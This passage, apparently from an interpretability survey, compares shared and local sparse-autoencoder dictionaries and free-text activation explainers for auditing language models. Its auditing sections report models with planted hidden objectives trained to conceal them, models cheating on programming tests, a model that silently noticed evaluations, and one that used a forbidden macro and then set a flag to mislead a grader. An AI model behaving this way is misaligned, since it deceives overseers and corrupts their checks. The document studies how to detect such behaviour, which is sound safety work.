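Whether an auditor needs to match entries depends on the task. Someone looking for signs of deception can search eight lists separately and stop at the first convincing latent. Someone who wants to remove the concept has to find every latent that carries it, and someone comparing two versions has to know which latents correspond. A table of matches could supply this information, but the matches depend on the test and threshold used, and a chain of matches can end at a latent that represents a different concept from the first.

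The most doubtful premise is that one shared dictionary can contain everything in the separate lists. A large enough dictionary could, but sharing is appealing in practice because it keeps the dictionary small.

### Finding one latent or all of them

Suppose an auditor has a separate dictionary of 16,384 latents for each of eight layers. The auditor then has 8 × 16,384 = 131,072 labels to check, compared with 16,384 for a shared dictionary the same size as one of the separate ones. At one minute per label, checking the separate dictionaries would take 273 eight-hour days, and checking the shared one would take 34.

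This comparison overstates the shared dictionary's advantage, because crosscoders with the same number of latents as a single-layer SAE often reconstruct less accurately. For the largest models, people couldn't read every label under either approach. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, suggests that fully describing these models' activations may require tens to hundreds of millions of latents. Checking 100 million labels at one minute each would take one person more than 800 years of full-time work. Language models can write and screen the labels, but they will make more mistakes when there are more labels. If a screening model wrongly flagged 1% of harmless latents, people would have to investigate about 1,300 false alarms with the eight dictionaries and about 160 with the shared one.

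Now suppose that a dangerous concept has one latent in each of the eight local dictionaries, and that the auditor has a 0.9 chance of recognising each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.1⁸ = 0.99999999

and the chance of finding all eight is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

In a shared dictionary, the concept might have only one latent, which the auditor again has a 0.9 chance of recognising.

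| What the auditor needs | Eight local latents | One shared latent | Shared dictionary that omits the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| To find any latent for the concept | over 0.9999999 | 0.9 | 0 |
| To find every latent for the concept | 0.43 | 0.9 | 0 |

Local dictionaries are therefore better for detection, and a shared dictionary is better for removal if it contains the concept. If the shared dictionary has a probability q of containing the concept, its chance of success at either task is 0.9q. This is higher than the local dictionaries' 0.43 for removal when q is above about 0.48, but lower than their chance of detection for any q.

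However, the auditor's mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If the same language model writes all the labels, it may mislabel the concept every time. If the auditor always recognises either all eight latents or none, the local dictionaries give a 0.9 chance of finding at least one and the same chance of finding all eight. Depending on how the mistakes are related, the chance of finding at least one can range from 0.9 to 1, and the chance of finding all eight from 0.2 to 0.9. The local dictionaries' advantage for detection is therefore largest when different people or methods check each dictionary.

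Removing a concept doesn't always require removing all eight latents, since removing it at one layer could be enough if later layers only pass it on. But in Laptev and colleagues' tests, removing only one of several active predecessors was usually not enough.

The evidence needed to judge a claim that a concept is absent depends on what the eight dictionaries cover. If they cover eight layers and the concept is present at all of them, finding its latent in one dictionary is enough to refute the claim. If they cover eight kinds of text, the concept might be active only in legal documents, and finding its latent in the medical dictionary would not help an auditor monitoring legal ones. To claim that the concept is inactive in all eight kinds of text, the auditor has to recognise all eight latents, which again has a probability of 0.43. Raising that to 0.9 would require recognising each latent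 with a probability of about 0.987.

### The argument for local dictionaries

The argument for local dictionaries also starts from claims that something is absent. An auditor who relies on a description of a model can't take account of anything the description leaves out. Shared dictionaries are still useful as a source of leads, because even a rough description can lead the auditor to a problem that tests on the model itself then confirm. But when an audit finds nothing, there is no lead to confirm, and the auditor's confidence depends entirely on how complete the description is.

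A shared dictionary is likely to leave out more than separate dictionaries do, because training favours what the layers, contexts or models have in common. A shared dictionary large enough to contain every local latent would avoid this and might still make comparisons easier, but it would have as many labels as the separate dictionaries combined.

The argument also assumes that the missing parts are likely to matter. This is plausible, because a developer would probably notice a dangerous behaviour that appeared everywhere, so the ones left for an auditor to find may be confined to unusual situations. But a local dictionary helps only if someone has fitted it to the right situation, so a dictionary for medical text is no use if the behaviour appears in contracts. Clustering activations automatically removes the need to guess the situation, but a situation that never occurs in the training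 text would still have no dictionary.

The last step is that an incomplete description can be worse than none, because people trust it. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous behaviour. The shared dictionary has a 50% chance of containing the relevant latent, and the auditor has a 0.9 chance of recognising it, so the audit finds the behaviour 45% of the time. If it never raises a false alarm, the chance that a model has the behaviour after a clean audit is

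(0.1 × 0.55) / (0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9) ≈ 0.058

The audit has reduced the risk from 10% to about 6%. A 99% detection rate would have reduced it to about 0.1%. The 6% estimate is useful, but a developer who treats the clean result as proof and drops other safeguards could be worse off than with no audit.

Local dictionaries can mislead auditors in the same way. An auditor who has removed seven of a concept's eight latents may believe the concept is gone. The danger comes from gaps whose size the auditor can't estimate, which is a reason to prefer local dictionaries only where their gaps are smaller.

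### Vocabularies that people name beforehand

A researcher can choose the concepts first instead of running an open-ended search for features. A concept activation vector (CAV) represents a concept a person has named, such as "striped". The researcher collects images of striped things and a set of random images, runs both through a network, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at one layer. The CAV is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary.

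The TCAV score measures how much a concept matters to a network's classification of images. It is the share of images in a class, such as zebras, for which a tiny step along the concept activation vector (CAV) raises the network's score for that class. A TCAV score of 0.8 for "striped" means that the step raises the zebra score on 80% of zebra images.

Naming concepts beforehand limits the auditor's work to the concepts people have chosen. It also lets different auditors use the same names and example images. The disadvantage is that the chosen concepts won't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

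Even a common name doesn't guarantee a common meaning across layers. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call two CAVs consistent if adding them at their own layers has the same effect. If f is the part of the network that turns the activation a₁ at one layer into a₂ at a later one, then for every input

f(a₁ + v₁) = a₂ + v₂

Suppose f sets negative numbers to zero, and v₁ = 1. If a₁ = 1, then a₂ = 1 and f(a₁ + v₁) = 2, so v₂ must be 1. If a₁ = −3, then a₂ = 0 and f(a₁ + v₁) = 0, so v₂ must be 0. No single v₂ works for both inputs. Neural networks rely on such nonlinear steps, and Nicolson and colleagues conclude that CAVs can't be consistent across layers. They recommend building CAVs at several layers instead of relying on one.

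A CAV can also respond to properties its name doesn't mention. If the striped images in the collection also tend to be red, a CAV for stripes may respond to red as well. In a skin cancer task, Nicolson and colleagues found that such entanglement made the results impossible to interpret. The choice of comparison images could also substantially change what a CAV meant, so two auditors would need to share those images as well as the name.

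He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, tried to remove the inconsistency by combining a concept's CAVs from all layers into one. They compress each layer's CAV to a common size, train a network to bring the compressed versions closer together, and merge them. They then translate the merged vector back into each layer's activation space and calculate the score there.

Merging made the scores much more consistent between layers. In GoogleNet, an image classifier, the standard deviation of the "dotted" score for zebras across layers fell from 0.218 to 0.019. The average score for "striped" fell only from 0.78 to 0.70, so the most relevant concept still ranked highest. The merged vectors were also harder to manipulate. When He and colleagues altered the example images to make "dotted" look important at one layer, the ordinary score there rose from 0.52 to 0.96, while the merged score rose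 only from 0.38 to 0.49.

The training loss for merging the vectors includes the variance of the scores across layers, so the method produces agreement partly because He and colleagues trained it to. If "dotted" mattered at only one layer, the merged vector could hide this. Elements, a set of artificial images that Nicolson and colleagues built with known links between concepts and classes, could help test for such errors. Researchers could train a network on it, measure the effect of a concept at each layer by direct intervention, and check whether merging preserves real differences.

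In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) choose the number of concepts before training but not their names. They attach a small adapter module to each of several layers of a language model. Each adapter turns the activations into a short list of concept values, and the final classifier receives only these values. The concepts emerge during training, and language models then name them from the phrases that activate them most.

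This is a mixture of local and shared. Each layer's adapter computes concept 7, say, in its own way, but the classifier gives concept 7 the same weight at every layer. For one possible answer, such as "anger",

contribution = layer weight × concept value × classifier weight

Suppose the classifier's weight for concept 7 is 0.5. If one layer has a weight of 0.6 and a concept value of 2, it contributes 0.5 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.6. If another has a weight of 0.4 and a concept value of −1, it contributes 0.5 × 0.4 × (−1) = −0.2. The auditor can add these contributions exactly, but the two concept values might represent different things, so each layer's version of a concept gets its own name.

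Everything the classifier uses must pass through the concept values, so in that respect coverage is complete. The layers that produce the values are still unexplained, and one value can carry several kinds of information. The restriction also reduces accuracy. On a task with 28 emotion labels, the average F1 score was 0.459, compared with 0.523 for an unrestricted model. Adding the adapters to a frozen model that had already learned the task brought the score to 0.509. A version with an adapter only at the final layer also scored 0.459, so spreading the concepts over several layers gave the auditor more detail without changing accuracy.

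A vocabulary can also combine named and learned concepts. Steerling-8B, a language model described in Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, divides its internal representations into about 33,000 concepts specified by people, about 100,000 learned during training, and a remainder. An auditor would mainly need to know how much of the model's behaviour depends on the remainder.

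### A shared core with local additions

Auditors could keep a shared dictionary and add local latents only where it does badly. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, do this for different kinds of text. They freeze a general SAE, run it on text from one domain, and train a small second SAE on the error:

error = x − x̂

final reconstruction = x̂ + reconstruction of the error

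The general SAE's latents activate exactly as they did before, so their labels are as accurate as they ever were. Each addition had 1,024 latents, with about five active per token. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the effect on explained variance was:

| Text | General SAE | With the addition for that text |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 |
| United Nations debates | 0.693 | 0.774 |

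The additions hardly affected general text, where explained variance stayed between 0.717 and 0.719. Using all three at once also worked, with scores of 0.770 on the debates and 0.715 on general text. Retraining the whole SAE on the debates raised its score there to 0.850 but lowered it to 0.515 on general text, so an auditor who did this would lose the shared dictionary in exchange for a better local one.

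Most of the benefit seems to come from freezing the old latents rather than from training on the error. When Koriagin and colleagues instead added 1,024 randomly initialised latents to the frozen dictionary and trained only those, explained variance on the debates was also 0.774, with 64 active latents per token compared with 61.

Sharing a core dictionary and adding a small dictionary for each context reduces the review load. A core of 16,384 latents with eight additions of 1,024 has 24,576 labels to review, less than a fifth of the 131,072 in eight full dictionaries. But the additions can hide errors in the core. If the core reconstructs a feature at only 70% of its proper strength, an addition can learn a latent for the other 30%. An auditor who then removes only the core latent leaves part of the feature behind. The additions can also compensate for a faulty core latent's effect on the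 reconstruction, but they can't correct a misleading label or make the latent activate when it should.

Additions can also duplicate one another. Each of Koriagin and colleagues' additions learns from the core's error independently of the others, so two of them could learn the same missing feature. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a way to avoid this when combining several SAEs for one layer. Pooling them produces redundant latents, so the method trains each SAE on what the previous ones failed to reconstruct. But the result then depends on the training order, which is a disadvantage for an auditor. A chemistry addition might have different latents if it were trained after a Russian one instead of before it.

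The same design could cover layers or models, with a crosscoder as the core and a small SAE for each layer's error. Jiralerspong and Bricken similarly reserve latents for each model, but they train them together with the shared latents. Freezing the core first lets auditors keep using its labels when a new version of the model arrives, although they would have to check that the labels still hold.

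A vocabulary that combines a shared core with context-specific additions needs a record of how the two relate. For a latent in the chemistry addition, the record might list the most similar latent in the core, the test and text used to compare them, and how similar they are. It could also include the latent's recall on chemistry passages and how many of five training runs produced it. Latents with no good match in the core need an entry too, since they may matter most.

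Lan and colleagues propose a similar system for interpretability research in general, which tracks the experiments, assumptions and other claims that each claim depends on. If someone later shows that two latents don't match, auditors can see which conclusions to withdraw. They could also use the record to judge how fragile a conclusion is. If a claim about eight layers depends on eight matches all being correct, and each independently has a 0.9 chance of being correct, the chance that they all are is again 0.43. A claim that needs only one of the eight to be correct is much safer.

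Auditors could make their results agree, and their audits easier to compare, by using the same core, additions and matching rule, but they would also repeat any mistake in those choices. A second auditor can better test a claim about the model by retraining the additions from new seeds, using a different reasonable matching rule, and checking whether the claim still holds, even if the individual latents have changed.

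## What audits have found with fixed dictionaries and without them

Researchers can test an auditing tool with an auditing game. One group trains a model to have a hidden problem, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. Because the first group knows the problem, it can check whether the auditors are right, which nobody can do in an ordinary audit.

### A model with a hidden objective

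Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the target, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, got its hidden objective. Its early training text included synthetic documents about a made-up paper attributed to Oxford researchers. According to the documents, all reward models (the models that score answers during training) share 52 mistaken preferences. These range from harmless ones, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, to dangerous ones, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Later training taught the target to act on 47 of these preferences and hide the reason. An auditor wins by finding the common cause of the odd habits, which is that the model exploits what it has learned about errors in reward models.

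*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective. People can't play again once they know the answer, so later researchers gave the game to AI agents. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an Anthropic study from 2025, an agent with chat, training-data search and interpretability tools won 13% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%. The researchers also used this game while developing the agent, so these rates may overstate how well it would do on a new target.

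Audits have found that data search and interpretability tools were key to success, but that the value of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) depended on its training text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that auditing agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, but failed with one whose training text left out the documents about an invented paper.

This result favours fitting a dictionary to the model under audit. But an outside auditor may not have access to the developer's training data, and with access, the auditor may not need the SAE. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that such an SAE is mainly a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. When they let agents search only the early training text, the agents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately.

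### One dictionary for 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues went beyond a single hidden objective by making 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in some models with example conversations and in others with synthetic documents describing it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

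The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers ran each condition 16 times per target, for 896 runs in all.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools did not use the target's internals. They used a second language model to write many varied prompts, ran the target on them and gave the agent the results. The agent succeeded in 58% of runs with the best one, which had the target continue fragments of plain text. The SAE gave little benefit on any type of target.

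The way the agents received the SAE's output could explain much of this. They could not choose which text to run through it and instead got the latents that were active on 50 generic prompts, although some of the planted behaviours appear only in particular situations. The tool started with the 50 strongest latents per token, which is too many to read, so a language model removed those about grammar and other surface details. It then discarded every token whose remaining latents had no common theme. This step could easily have removed a single important latent that appeared among unrelated ones.

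The SAE did help in one case that Sheshadri and colleagues describe in detail. One target criticised AI regulation when users asked about specific laws. The agent found this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with the SAE, which showed latents for AI governance and criticism of government. If the SAE made no difference, a gap this large in its favour would occur less than 1% of the time, but the researchers picked this example from 56 targets. Two of the prompt-writing tools succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same target.

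In another case, the dictionary had a relevant latent and the audit still failed. The target cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. The SAE showed a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap, in which a tool produces good evidence but the agent does not form the right hypothesis from it. Extra evidence can also distract an agent. On targets trained more strongly against confessing, tools that used the model's internals lowered the success rate by almost four percentage points on average.

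All 56 targets shared one published SAE, made for layer 50 of the original Llama. Nobody trained a dictionary on any of the targets, so these results cannot show whether local dictionaries would have done better.

### Descriptions in free text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has no fixed list of latents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the model they are studying. The verbalizer V reads an activation x and writes a short text about it. The reconstructor R reads only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises

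loss = average of ‖x − R(V(x))‖²

The text takes the place of an SAE's active latents. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent, but the verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because it writes words, which cannot change by small amounts. It writes several texts for each activation, and training makes it more likely to write texts like the ones that gave the best reconstructions.

This loss doesn't require the text to make sense to people, so the two models could develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. In early experiments without this step, some runs produced garbled text. The finished NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance. Paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French reduced this only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in their ordinary meaning.

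Anthropic used an NLA to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the NLA's texts described the user as a native Russian speaker well before the model wrote any Russian, and before the prompt mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the model from answering in Russian. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples in the data.

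The NLA also gave evidence that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. The researchers took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had a language model judge whether any of the NLA's texts about them referred to an evaluation. In ten of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness by this measure, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic tended to lower the measure, and steering the model towards or away from evaluation awareness moved it in the expected direction. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, however, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model stated it, probably because the 50 sampled tokens missed the short passages where the model did so.

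NLAs also produce false claims. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the Opus 4.6 NLA named a specific chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check only claims about the input text, since they had no known answers for claims about what the model believes. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it could infer something that the activation does not contain.

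The verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. An SAE can process far more text.

### An NLA and an SAE on the same target

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the two tools on the model with the hidden objective. They trained an NLA and an SAE at the same layer, just before the middle of the model, on general text without the invented documents. Agents with the NLA could identify the root cause without seeing any training data. The SAE did not reliably help agents, whatever other tools they had. It had latents for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for errors in reward models.

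The NLA had an advantage besides free text, because both of its parts started as copies of the target, whose weights already contained knowledge of the invented paper. When the verbalizer described an activation about chocolate in a recipe, the information about the paper may have come from the verbalizer's own weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept something like this, and interpret the result as drawing out knowledge hidden in the target. Drawing out that knowledge is useful in an audit, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of replacing a fixed list with free text. They also report, without having studied it carefully, that NLAs transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model. A researcher could therefore train an NLA from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 and check whether its descriptions still mention reward models when it is applied to the target's activations.

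The choice of layer also mattered. The output of an NLA two-thirds of the way through the model often included the target's odd habits but not reward models, so an auditor who examined only that layer would have missed the cause of those habits.

### What free text makes harder

An SAE's latents are numbered, so if one auditor finds that latent 812 is active in 2% of one model's replies and 6% of the next version's, another auditor with the same dictionary can repeat the count exactly. With an NLA, an auditor first has to decide which phrases mean the same thing, and the verbalizer may word its description of the same activation differently on another run.

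The measurements of evaluation awareness show how much can depend on such decisions. The judging model agreed with the researchers on 97% of 186 examples, and a transcript counted as aware if the judge flagged any of its 50 texts. If the judge wrongly flagged just 1% of texts, independently of one another, the share of transcripts it would flag by mistake is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

The judge flagged only two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both about designing evaluations, so its real error rate on ordinary coding transcripts must be much lower than 1%. The 97% agreement could not have established this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare evaluations, not to estimate how often the model believes it is being evaluated.

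Matching is also harder, because only the label test, one of the four tests for whether two latents are the same, applies directly to texts. The reconstructor partly makes up for this by turning texts into vectors that researchers can compare. In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text, reconstructed both versions and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. But reconstructed vectors belong to one layer of one model, so they can't show whether texts from two layers describe the same thing.

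An auditor also can't go through an NLA's whole vocabulary, as they could in principle with a dictionary. A text may not mention deception because the verbalizer used its limited space for whatever helped the reconstruction most. Dictionaries have gaps too, but an auditor can measure a latent's recall and report it under the latent's number, which others can look up.

### Attributing a behaviour to latents

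Fixed latents also allow results to be averaged over many prompts. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) do this in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* to find the latents that cause a behaviour. Their earlier work at OpenAI, which found the "toxic persona" latent, started from the latents whose activity differed most between two models, but those latents may not cause the behaviour being studied.

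The new method needs only one model. It estimates how much less likely a given answer would become if a latent's direction had its average value in the prompt. Testing this separately for each latent would take too long, since their SAEs typically have about two million. They use the gradient g instead, which shows how the answer's loss responds to small changes in the activation x. If x̄ is the average activation over many prompts, then

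attribution of latent i = −(g · dᵢ) × ((x − x̄) · dᵢ)

If a latent's direction is 2 above its average in the prompt and g · dᵢ is −0.2, its attribution is 0.4, so returning it to its average would raise the loss by about 0.4. Another latent could be 5 above its average but have a gradient of only −0.01, which gives an attribution of 0.05. Ranking by activity would put the second latent first, although it affects the loss much less. The estimate is poor when the gradient changes a lot between x and x̄.

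To concentrate on the behaviour, the researchers compare a bad answer with a good answer to the same prompt. The prompt's activations are the same in both cases, so the difference in attribution comes only from the gradients:

difference = −((g_bad − g_good) · dᵢ) × ((x − x̄) · dᵢ)

A latent that makes both answers equally likely cancels out. The researchers then average the difference over tokens and prompts.

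Researchers compared two ways of selecting latents in a model with emergent misalignment, caused by training on false health information, and in a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have. In both cases, the 100 latents with the largest attribution differences included more that could steer the behaviour than the 100 with the largest activity differences. The same latent came first both times. Strengthening it in models without these problems raised misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable endorsements by 40%, more than any other latent tested.

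The clearest practical benefit of a shared dictionary in these studies is that two separate investigations led to the same numbered entry, so the researchers could see at once that the problems might have a common cause. If they had fitted a separate dictionary to each model, they would have had to match the entries first and might have missed the link.

The evidence for the latent's label was mixed. The passages that activated it most were political arguments, but steering with it produced aggressive, incendiary text, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing named it "provocative". Almost any model that writes incendiary text will score as misaligned, so the steering result alone doesn't show that this latent caused the original failures. The attribution scores are better evidence that it did, but they don't depend on the encoder, because the formula uses only the latent's direction, whether or not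 the SAE would have counted the latent as active.

### Comparing the tools with reading the transcript

An auditor can often learn a lot just by reading what a model wrote. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether access to activations adds anything. They looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after they renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

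Claude Opus 4.8 then received the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some versions of the test, it could also use an SAE, an NLA or an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. With the SAE, each request returned the labels of the 15 strongest latents at up to 32 tokens. None of the three tools improved the predictions, and the result was the same for a second target and with predictors from two other companies.

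The tools sometimes gave the predictor useful clues, but they misled it about as much as they helped. Their output usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which were already visible in the conversation, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. The NLA's texts included an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

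This is consistent with the NLA's success with the hidden objective, because the model's answers there left out the crucial fact. Karvonen and colleagues also did not allow steering, since an agent that can intervene could simply run the experiment. Their result mainly counts against using activation readings to explain behaviour whose likely causes are already visible.

Karvonen and colleagues say that Anthropic frequently uses tools that read a model's activations in the system cards it publishes with new models, but that most of the case studies don't report what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone. A system card might say that a model considered it legitimate to bypass its permissions. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them had it considered this illegitimate, and the researchers think activation readings provide limited evidence about what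 a model would otherwise have done.

### What the laboratories do now

Anthropic's published audits use both a fixed dictionary of SAE latents and free-text descriptions from an NLA. When Opus 4.6 used a calculator rigged to return 492, it reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's texts suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand. An attribution graph built from SAE latents supported this, since latents for numbers ending in 91 were active before the calculator ran. In a training transcript from Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a macro after being told not to, then set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. It wrote nothing about its reasons, but the NLA's texts described an attempt to mislead a grader.

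Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, begins his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which influenced his thinking. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe their team's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them.

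Anthropic has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now gives more weight to work that could help safety within about 18 months, such as catching misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down and finding the causes of particular incidents. These tasks depend less on a complete list of features than enumerative safety does.

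None of these audits compared the same auditor's performance with a shared dictionary and with local dictionaries, and none of the comparisons between tools included a crosscoder. The two SAEs in the hidden-objectives game come closest to such a comparison, but they differed in whether their training text included certain documents, not in how many layers, contexts or models they covered.

The closest comparison of local and shared descriptions comes from work on the Jacobian lens, which has no dictionary. The lens reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers, using one matrix per layer that averages the effects of small changes in the activations over many tokens. In *The J++ Lens*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) sorted the activations at each layer into clusters, fitted a matrix to each cluster, and combined these into a single matrix with learned weights. In their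 tests, the combined matrix revealed intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably than the original did. But the weights mostly discarded clusters that gave poor readings. Fitting local matrices helped the researchers decide what to leave out of the shared one, and they did not need to keep the local matrices afterward.
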